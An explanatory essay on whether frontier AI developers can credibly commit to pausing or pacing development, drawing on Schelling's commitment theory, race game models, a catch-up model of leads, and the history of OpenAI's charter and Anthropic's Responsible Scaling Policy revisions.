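# Can an AI developer credibly commit to not building advanced AI?

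## What would a commitment not to build advanced AI consist of?

A commitment not to build advanced AI is a promise by a company or government not to develop AI beyond a certain level of capability, either permanently or until a stated condition is met. The promise matters most when it comes from a frontier developer, a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. People who want these developers to stop or at least slow down fear that AI systems could help someone build weapons, or could escape human control, before anyone knows how to prevent it.

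Some of that worry now comes from industry leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, report that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction right but left the details open. They also point out that a company can slow only itself. Much of the value of one company's stopping therefore depends on how the others respond, and they have little reason to respond to a promise they do not believe.

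### Where a developer could stop

Developing a frontier model starts with compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns from a large amount of data. Pretraining produces the model weights, a set of learned numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Staff then test the model and use it inside the company, sometimes for research into its successor. Finally, the company releases it to customers.

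A developer could stop at any of these points. It gives up the least by stopping just before release, but this also achieves the least, because the weights already exist. A thief can copy them, and the developer can keep using the model internally. Internal use matters a good deal if the worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A Carnegie Endowment primer from September 2024 therefore suggests that a developer without adequate safeguards should not even store a sufficiently dangerous model, and should probably pause development once warning signs appear. OpenAI's policy at the time, as the primer describes it, set separate limits on release and further development, based on the risk that remained after safeguards. The company would release only models graded "medium" or lower, and would further develop only models graded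 "high" or lower.

Proposals aimed at states tend to call for earlier intervention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a legal and technical regime to block training runs above a set amount of computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also calls for a halt before training, arguing that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. Its draft agreement restricts research as well as hardware, because better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same chips. The paper estimates that inspectors would have to reduce the minimum size of the chip clusters they monitor by a factor of three each year to maintain the same limit on capabilities.

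### Renouncing, pausing and pacing

A developer that renounces a technology promises never to build it, while one that pauses stops only temporarily. The condition that ends a pause is usually the most important part of the promise. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established". Someone has to set those bars and judge when a developer has met them, and a developer that does both for itself has committed to little.

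Pacing means continuing development at a deliberately slower rate. In his essay, Amodei asks for this and adds that progress will still seem fast. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto the back.

Pacing is the easiest of these to promise and the hardest to check. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, mentions an American aid agency that announced in 1950 that it would give larger allotments to European countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. The agency had never fixed the base figures, so nobody could tell afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the plan persuaded few people. A company's promise to slow down has the same problem, because outsiders don't know how fast it would otherwise have gone. Pachocki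 has proposed a partial solution, summarised by Kaplan, that would turn pacing into a series of conditional pauses. Developers would adopt common limits, based partly on how well their pretrained models compress text, and each developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone.

Any of these promises can be unilateral. Twenty companies signed the same pledges at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, but each committed only itself. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest line, a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. That condition concerns the company's own model, unlike the condition in "we stop if they stop," which depends on what rivals do.

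Schelling worked out who needs the power to make that second kind of promise when two players would both gain if both held back, but each is tempted to cheat while the other holds back. If they move in turn, only the second mover needs it, because the first has already acted, but if they move at the same time, both do. A company that offers to stop once its rivals have stopped is making the second mover's promise, which has value for a rival willing to go first. If every company makes this offer and none goes first, none will stop, and they will need a multilateral agreement in which all take on binding obligations at once.

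### Why a sincere promise can fail

Schelling's essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). According to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), theorists of cooperative games had until then largely assumed away the problem of commitment. Schelling asked how people bind themselves, and answered that they do so through "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

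His example is a man who wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him and wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Just saying so doesn't work, because the seller knows he would go higher. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at any higher price would now leave him more than $1,000 worse off than walking away. His claim is now true, and he can back it up by showing the seller the bet.

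A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, either because keeping it will still be the promiser's best choice when the time comes or because the promiser has made breaking it impossible. In lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) sorts the ways to make a commitment credible into reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk.

Good faith is not enough to make a commitment credible. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go and a prisoner who would gladly swear not to inform on him. Both want the deal, but they may find no way to make it, because nothing would hold the prisoner to his word once he was free. For the same reason, Schelling counts being open to lawsuits among a corporation's privileges: "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise".

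*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes the general problem, which economists call time inconsistency. Its simplest example is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. The government announces that it will never pay for dams and levees, but people expect it to protect any houses that are already standing, so they build, and it does. The government may be sincere when it makes the announcement, but once the houses are there, protecting them is the better policy.

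The mathematics shows where the promise loses its force. Let a government choose policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ in two periods, while people make decisions $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $S(x_1,x_2,\pi_1,\pi_2)$ measure how well things turn out. People look ahead, so their first decision depends on the policy they expect later: $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. Their second is $x_2 = X_2(x_1,\pi_1,\pi_2)$. A government that decides afresh in the second period takes $x_1$ as settled and chooses $\pi_2$ so that

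$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

The best plan, seen from the start, has one more term on the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

That term is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier decisions. It drops out in the second period because those decisions have already been made. For an AI developer, $\pi_2$ is what it does when it could train the model it promised not to build. The earlier decisions $x_1$ are those of rivals who slowed down, regulators who held off and researchers who joined the developer, all partly because they expected it not to build the model. By then, the developer has already received those benefits, which are most of what the promise was for.

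The policymaker in Kydland and Prescott's model weighs the entire future correctly and wants what is best for everyone, but still goes back on its announcements, so short-sightedness is not the cause. A company with investors and competitors should expect to feel at least as much pressure to break its commitments.

### Four tests for a promise

Outsiders can use four tests to decide whether to rely on a developer's promise not to build advanced AI. The promise must be specific enough to be broken, outsiders must be able to see a breach, a breach must leave the developer worse off than keeping the promise would, and the developer must not be free to rewrite the terms.

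Many published promises are not specific enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they had a policy of pausing development when safeguards fall short. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable", and it is hard to think of any conduct that would violate this. Meta made a firmer promise to stop, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so the promise could cease to apply if a rival released an equally dangerous model.

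Schelling's explanation of why vagueness undermines threats also applies to commitments. If nobody has defined the limit objectively, then when the time comes both sides may prefer to conclude that nobody has crossed it. He also advised against tying a threat to a critical amount of wrongdoing that counts as intolerable, which is close to how the Seoul signatories defined their risk thresholds. Where harm builds up step by step, he thought a modest response to each step was more believable than one enormous response at the end.

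A commitment often has to cover something observable in place of what people actually care about. A man who buys votes in a secret ballot cannot see how anyone voted, so he may have to make payment depend on whether his candidate wins. Nobody can observe "dangerous capability" directly either, so agreements use proxies such as chips, electricity or pretraining scores. These proxies can stop tracking dangerous capability. The pretraining measure in Pachocki's proposal, for instance, does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could respect a limit on it while using reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable.

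The 1980 edition of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* describes a small game in which a player's commitment holds only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than 2, the player's gain from breaking it. A smaller penalty changes nobody's expectations and only leaves the player worse off. With AI, neither the penalty nor the gain is known. The usual penalty is damage to reputation, and Schelling thought that could be enough between parties who expect to keep dealing with each other, since each stands to lose a long run of future agreements. It looks much weaker if a developer believes that the next model will settle the contest, a possibility that race models include.

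The house-buyer's scheme is weak because its terms can be rewritten. The seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A company that writes, interprets and can amend its own safety policy can release itself without anyone else's agreement, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge to pause. In Schelling's stronger version, the buyer's board of directors has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months.

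Some power to amend the commitment is still worth having, because a limit on AI could turn out to be set in the wrong place. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* makes a similar point about bailouts, observing that a strict rule against them would leave innocent flood victims on their own. But it matters who holds the power to amend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger from a model depends partly on whether developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". For a commitment, the important condition is that they are required to.

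### Who has to believe it

Schelling remarks that a person can prove their health by calling on a reputable doctor and their income by showing audited books. The right proof depends on the claim, and for a promise to stop building AI, it also depends on who wants the proof.

Rivals need to know whether a secret training run is under way, and to know early enough to react. They have the expertise to judge technical records, but they are also the people developers least want to show them to, so most schemes use an inspector as an intermediary. Governments can demand records by law, but only within their own borders. A foreign government also worries that the company's home state may be continuing the work elsewhere, and no company can rule that out.

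The public cannot read training logs, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any public answer about who controls a frontier system should name the person responsible for the decision and include a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a means of stopping that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation. They prefer an admission that a company has never stopped anything to a description of its process. An outside supervisor would see the full record of each decision, and the public would get a summary.

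Employees may see the work itself, so they could be the first to notice a breach, but most of them don't decide whether to build. Some already doubt their employers. Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of racing toward self-improving systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that survival requires coordination to slow down. Seeing a colleague object, win the argument and keep the job would probably persuade people like these more than a published policy would. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the whole factory, and nobody may punish the worker for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same protection for anyone who says no to an AI project.

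## Why does competition make it hard for one developer to stop?

Even a developer that sincerely wants less danger has to consider what its rivals will do if it stops. That depends on how much each rival wants to win and how dangerous it thinks the next model will be. A small game with invented numbers shows how strongly the danger affects their choices.

### Two versions of the race

Companies A and B each decide whether to build a more advanced AI. If neither builds, each gets 3. If one builds alone and nothing goes wrong, the builder gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both build and nothing goes wrong, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 3 on average. A catastrophe leaves both with 0.

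Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if one company builds and 30% if both do. Building alone is then worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the other payoffs are calculated the same way. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0.8, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0.8 | 2.1, 2.1 |

If developer B stops, developer A gets 4 by building and 3 by stopping. If B builds, A gets 2.1 by building and 0.8 by stopping. A does better by building in either case, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build and get 2.1 each, though they would each get 3 if both stopped.

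Now keep the prizes the same and raise the risk to 50% with one builder and 60% with two.

| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **A builds** | 2.5, 0.5 | 1.2, 1.2 |

A now does better by stopping if B stops, but still does better by building if B builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each could leave and catch a hare alone. Both stopping and both building are stable outcomes. If A thinks B will stop with probability $x$, A should stop when $3x + 0.5(1-x)$ is greater than $2.5x + 1.2(1-x)$, which is true when $x$ is above about 58%.

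In the stag hunt, evidence that A has stopped is enough to make B want to stop too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence gives B a reason to build, and only a penalty bigger than the gain from cheating (here 1) will stop it. With these prizes, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk from building alone rises above 40%.

Real companies disagree about the risk, though, and one unworried rival is enough to start the race. Suppose B believes the numbers behind the prisoner's dilemma and A believes the numbers behind the stag hunt. B will build whatever A does. A knows this and builds too, even though it thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not, because its payoff is 1.2 if it builds and 0.5 if it doesn't.

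However, A should stop even if B doesn't when a second builder adds enough risk. For example, if the risk is 50% with one builder and 85% with two, joining the race is worth 0.45 to A and staying out is worth 0.5. Much of the dispute over whether one developer should pause alone is about how much risk the extra builder adds.

### Trading safety for speed

A developer can also keep building and choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013), models that choice as a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

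A team values its own safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ is the teams' enmity. At $e=0$ they don't care who wins, and at $e=1$ they think a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe. $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

The amount of safety the teams choose depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses $s = \mu/(ne)$, up to the maximum of 1. A little extra safety pays off in the $1/n$ of cases where the team wins. It also lowers the chance of winning by $1/\mu$ per unit, and each lost victory costs $es$. The team adds safety until these balance.
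- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses $s = c/(e(n-1)+1)$, again up to 1.
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses $s = \Delta/e$, up to 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the runner-up. With any more safety than that, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake.

With $\mu = 2$ and full enmity, these formulas give the following chances of catastrophe.

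| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity brings the 60% down to 20%. More teams usually make things worse, but an extra team can help when each team knows its own capability and cares little about losing, because the winner is then likely to be skilled enough to take more precautions. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team an added reason to take fewer precautions. Inspections that reveal how capable everyone is without showing that anyone is holding back could therefore increase the danger.

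No team in this model can stop, but we can compare races with different numbers of teams. With no knowledge, the risk falls from 60% with five teams to 50% with four. At full enmity, a team that left would gain nothing from this reduction, since it places no value on a rival's safe victory. The model therefore gives a reason why no team would leave, but it doesn't support the claim that leaving makes the world more dangerous. To support that claim, the teams would have to differ in how careful they are.

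### The case against stopping alone

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, with a version that dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it argues, the world could end up more dangerous. The least careful companies would then decide how fast the field moved, and the one that had paused could no longer study safety on the most advanced models. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

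In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also says that it managed its existing safeguards at reasonable cost, but that the next ones might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. A company that promised to stop until it had such security would have to stop for a very long time.

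The other difficulty is that the evidence of risk is inconclusive. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the models are low-risk, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Longer studies don't finish before stronger models are released. In the game above, a company that pauses on such evidence may not change its rivals' estimate of the risk, in which case they will carry on.

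A month earlier, the chief executive, Amodei, had made a broader version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He writes that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, and that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If all the companies in democracies stopped, he argues, authoritarian countries would keep going. He prefers to deny those countries chips and chip-making equipment, and let democracies use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

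By September he wanted developers to slow down, but he still thought the American lead limited how much they could. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow by more than their lead over authoritarian regimes.

The claim that a lone pause is futile is separate from the claim that it is harmful. If rivals would build the same thing nearly as fast, a lone pause is futile but does little harm. It does harm only if the pausing company is more careful than whoever takes its place, or would have used its position to make the others more careful. Anthropic may well be right that it meets one of these conditions, but any developer that thinks it is more careful than average can make the same argument, and if all of them do, none will stop.

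Outsiders also have trouble telling whether competition is really preventing a company from stopping or is just its excuse. David Sacks, a former Trump official, thinks slowing down lets adversaries catch up, but he still dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do it voluntarily. He wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know that their call for pacing was a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season stunt.

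### Investors, shares and staff

Financial pressure makes it even harder for one developer to pause alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that while Amodei was asking for slower progress, his company was preparing to sell shares to the public, advertising a potential market of $30 trillion and reporting two consecutive profitable quarters. Karpf grants that the concern may be genuine. But a company advertising a market of that size has to explain to investors why it would stop improving its product. It could keep selling its existing models during a pause, but customers would have a reason to leave as soon as a rival released something better.

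OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to see the problem. According to Berkowitz, he said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This is some evidence that a developer can turn down money for safety. It is weaker evidence that a developer can stop building advanced AI, since a private company still has investors and can go ahead with a postponed share offering later.

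Staff also have a financial stake. Amodei writes that Anthropic's employees have pledged to donate company shares worth billions of dollars, and that its co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. These pledges are generous, but the amount that reaches charity depends on the share price. An employee who would give up a personal fortune for a pause may hesitate to give up money meant for fighting disease. Amodei calls AI such a "glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain it at all. He is writing about governments, which have far more power to resist than a company does.

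### How long a leader can stay ahead after stopping

The claim that slowing is limited by the lead sounds like arithmetic: a country six months ahead can stop for six months. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows why that could be wrong. His model has a leader and a follower, separated by a gap in capability $G$. The follower makes progress partly through its own research, at speed $a$, and partly through diffusion, meaning that it picks up knowledge developed at the frontier. Diffusion closes a share $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks according to

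$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -a - \delta G.$$

Starting from a gap of $G_0$, the solution is

$$G(t) = G_0\,e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}\left(1 - e^{-\delta t}\right).$$

The follower catches up when $G(t)=0$. At that moment $e^{\delta t} = 1 + \delta G_0/a$, so the catch-up time is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln(1+u), \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}.$$

Here $u$ compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. To use the formula, one needs the lead in months. A follower that had been keeping pace was moving at speed $a + \delta G_0$, so it was $L = G_0/(a+\delta G_0)$ months behind. Dividing one by the other gives

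$$\frac{T^*}{L} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}.$$

For a six-month lead, Gan's figures imply that $u$ is about 3.9, so about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The ratio is then $4.9 \times 1.59 / 3.9$, or about 2, and the follower needs about 12 months to catch up. The follower slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped, because it has less left to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slower research.

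The 12-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's calculation. Gan takes it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and works out the diffusion share, $u$, that would make the two figures consistent. Nobody has measured $u$ directly. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, $u$ would be zero and a follower six months behind would take six months to catch up.

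A single company will usually have less room than this, and one that is level with its closest rival has none. With a two-month lead and the same 80% diffusion share, the ratio is still 2, so the company could stop for about four months. But for the share to stay the same with a smaller gap, knowledge has to spread three times as fast, at about 40% of the gap each month instead of 13%. If it spreads at the old rate, $u$ falls to 0.36 and the company could stop for only about 2.3 months.

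A leader can stay ahead if it slows down instead of halting. Gan shows that the follower never overtakes as long as the leader progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the six-month example, that research accounts for only a fifth of the follower's speed, so the leader could cut its pace by as much as 80% and stay in front indefinitely. At that pace, however, the gap would shrink towards zero, leaving the leader almost no time to respond to a surprise.

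Gan's formula also implies that reducing diffusion or the follower's own research would lengthen a pause. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, cutting either by 10% adds about 0.6 months. In the fuller version of his model, where compute grows and AI speeds up research, halving diffusion lets the leader pause for 15.2 months instead of 12. A company can reduce diffusion by better securing its weights and methods, since a rival that steals its model could erase its lead overnight.

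### Would a lone pause reduce the danger?

Gan uses the fuller model to estimate the chance of catastrophe before one side builds an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The chance is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research in the meantime, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. By these estimates, the leader pausing alone achieves nearly all the risk reduction of a joint pause.

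In the race, the leader's AI accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk and the follower's for 13, so a leader that makes its own AI safer removes most of the risk. This contradicts the claim that a lone pause makes the world less safe, at least for a developer that is ahead and is the main source of danger.

The numbers depend heavily on the scenario. Gan takes the starting level of danger from the AI Futures Project, which judges the chance of catastrophe from one country's unpaced development to be 75%. Three other assumptions affect the result of a lone pause.

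The largest assumption is that the danger from both countries ends when either of them finishes, for example because the winner uses its AI to defend everyone. Without that assumption, the follower goes on to build its own dangerous system, and the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. The pause becomes useful again if the follower learns to be careful. The risk falls to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. So a developer that stops has a strong reason to publish what it learns about safety, even if rivals it doesn't trust will use it.

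The leader must also use the pause for safety research. If it stops all research for the year and gives its compute to customers, the risk falls only to 71%, and the follower overtakes it. This is a problem for a company with impatient investors, who would like it to use idle chips to serve customers.

Gan assumes that, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists. If it takes 36 months instead, one developer pausing alone at the best moment lowers the risk from 87% to 49%.

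Some kinds of restraint increase the risk even in Gan's scenario. A rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk hits a ceiling raises the overall risk from 80% to 97%. The rule does little early on and slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable. The follower then catches up, so two very capable systems are running at once, one of them unrestrained. This result is the model's best support for Anthropic's position. It is also a problem for promises such as "we will stop if the model becomes dangerous", which take effect late by design.

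Safety research may be less productive if a developer stops early. Gan assumes that a month of this research is equally productive at every level of capability. Amodei disagrees, and thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. He compares studying them to learning psychology from experiments on bacteria, and says current models are far more informative. If he is right, a developer makes more progress on safety in each month of a later pause, but it also runs more risk that a rival will catch up and have a dangerous system.

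### Replies to the race argument

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, objected that people in AI safety had dismissed slowing down without seriously examining it. She listed valuable technologies that societies had delayed or left alone, including some medical research, nuclear power and human cloning. She also questioned the comparison with an arms race because, unlike the winner of an ordinary arms race, a developer that wins an AI race may have built something that destroys everyone, including itself. Whether racing is wise then depends on how much it adds to that danger and how much safer the developer's AI would be than a rival's.

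Grace's examples are good evidence that slowing down isn't impossible, but they are less help to a company deciding whether to stop alone. Regulators or public opposition held back many of those technologies across a whole industry, so no firm risked losing customers to a competitor that carried on. She was also writing in December 2022, when commercial AI was a much smaller business. And she doesn't explain in the essay how rivals could verify a developer's claim to have slowed down.

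In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) dispute the national version of the argument. People who want the United States to race usually believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that this belief is also a reason not to race. A rival that expects to lose everything has a motive to attack before the leader finishes, haste makes developers more likely to lose control of the AI, and an AI that can overpower foreign states can also overpower democracy at home. They conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma (another name for the stag hunt), in which each would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other was doing so.

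This works only if governments themselves see the danger. An analyst may show that winning the race isn't worth the danger, but a government that still puts the risk at 20% will treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma and keep going. Even in a stag hunt, both sides will keep racing until each is confident that the other will stop. *The Manhattan Trap* makes a good case that verification would be worth having, but it leaves open whether anyone can make it reliable enough. Its argument is also about states, so it offers little help to a company with a rival.

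Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how large the lead would be, on which capabilities, and for how long. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. These are fair questions, and the race argument is much weaker if a few months' lead on the best model doesn't give a country a decisive advantage.

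Another reply accepts that the US is competing with China but denies that slowing down would make it lose. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the important American advantage is in compute, which he puts at about nine to one, rather than the few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so it could use some of its lead for safety and still keep up. He adds that pacing may slow development less than it seems to, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

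This argument addresses Amodei's worry about China better than it addresses Anthropic's worry about its competitors. It supports slowing down while the company keeps selling its models, but not an indefinite halt. It also depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips. Above all, the nine-to-one ratio is national, and a company that slows down alone also has to compete with other American developers, some of which have as much compute as it does.

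## What became of developers' promises to pause?

Between 2018 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published conditions under which they would or might stop work. Anthropic's promise was the most detailed, and in 2026 Anthropic openly took it back.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI feared that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

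OpenAI's promise went further than a pause, because the company would also put its staff and knowledge to work for a rival. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams cut corners because they dislike losing. OpenAI was promising to behave like a team that would be just as happy to see a careful rival win, and such a team has no reason to cut corners.

It is hard to say when the promise would apply, though. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and gave only an example of a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Nobody can measure that chance, and the charter names no one to estimate it. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the rival was value-aligned, and deciding that it was would end OpenAI's own attempt to build AGI. The rival also has to be ahead, so two laboratories at the same stage could each conclude that the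 clause didn't apply.

OpenAI kept its charter through its 2025 restructuring and still had it on its website in June 2026. But the new principles it published in April 2026 leave out the charter's promise to step aside. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls this a "180-degree shift" on competition, and heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a move towards economic and social questions. In its policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said five core principles guide its work. The company seems neither to have withdrawn the promise nor to have repeated it, and a rival would be unwise to count on it.

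### If-then commitments

Anthropic designed its RSP differently in September 2023, as an if-then commitment that depended on what its own models could do. If a model reaches a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or wait until it does.

Holden Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer on the idea gives an example. Suppose a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights.

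Karnofsky thought such commitments could appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Those who think dangerous models will arrive soon can expect safeguards soon, and those who think they will arrive late or never are agreeing to little more than some tests. This makes the promise easy to adopt, but it also means some supporters never expected to have to act on it.

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-3 called for strong measures against misuse, and for security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal a model's weights and even states could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, but promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In the policy's central clause, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in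 *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within months. OpenAI's set the firm limit on further development mentioned earlier. Google DeepMind's was more flexible. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The last option allowed it to continue development with, say, more precise early-warning tests. The company also decided case by case which safeguards each level of capability needed, so an outsider could not have told when safeguards were late.

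### Changes before 2026

Anthropic revised the RSP three times before it removed the pledge. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but loosened other requirements. Anthropic now had to run full evaluations every six months instead of every three, and a general duty to show that a model was far enough from the thresholds for stricter safeguards replaced tests specified in advance. A model's ability to replicate itself and adapt on its own no longer triggered those safeguards automatically.

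Anthropic admitted that it had not met every requirement of its policy in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for. These lapses were small, and outsiders know about them because Anthropic published them.

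Version 2.0 also widened an escape clause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, though many people read them as firm.

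In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to define tests for the next level before building models at the current one. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May, with ASL-4 still largely undefined. That same month, version 2.2 stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That is a fair point, but Anthropic changed the requirement just as it took effect.

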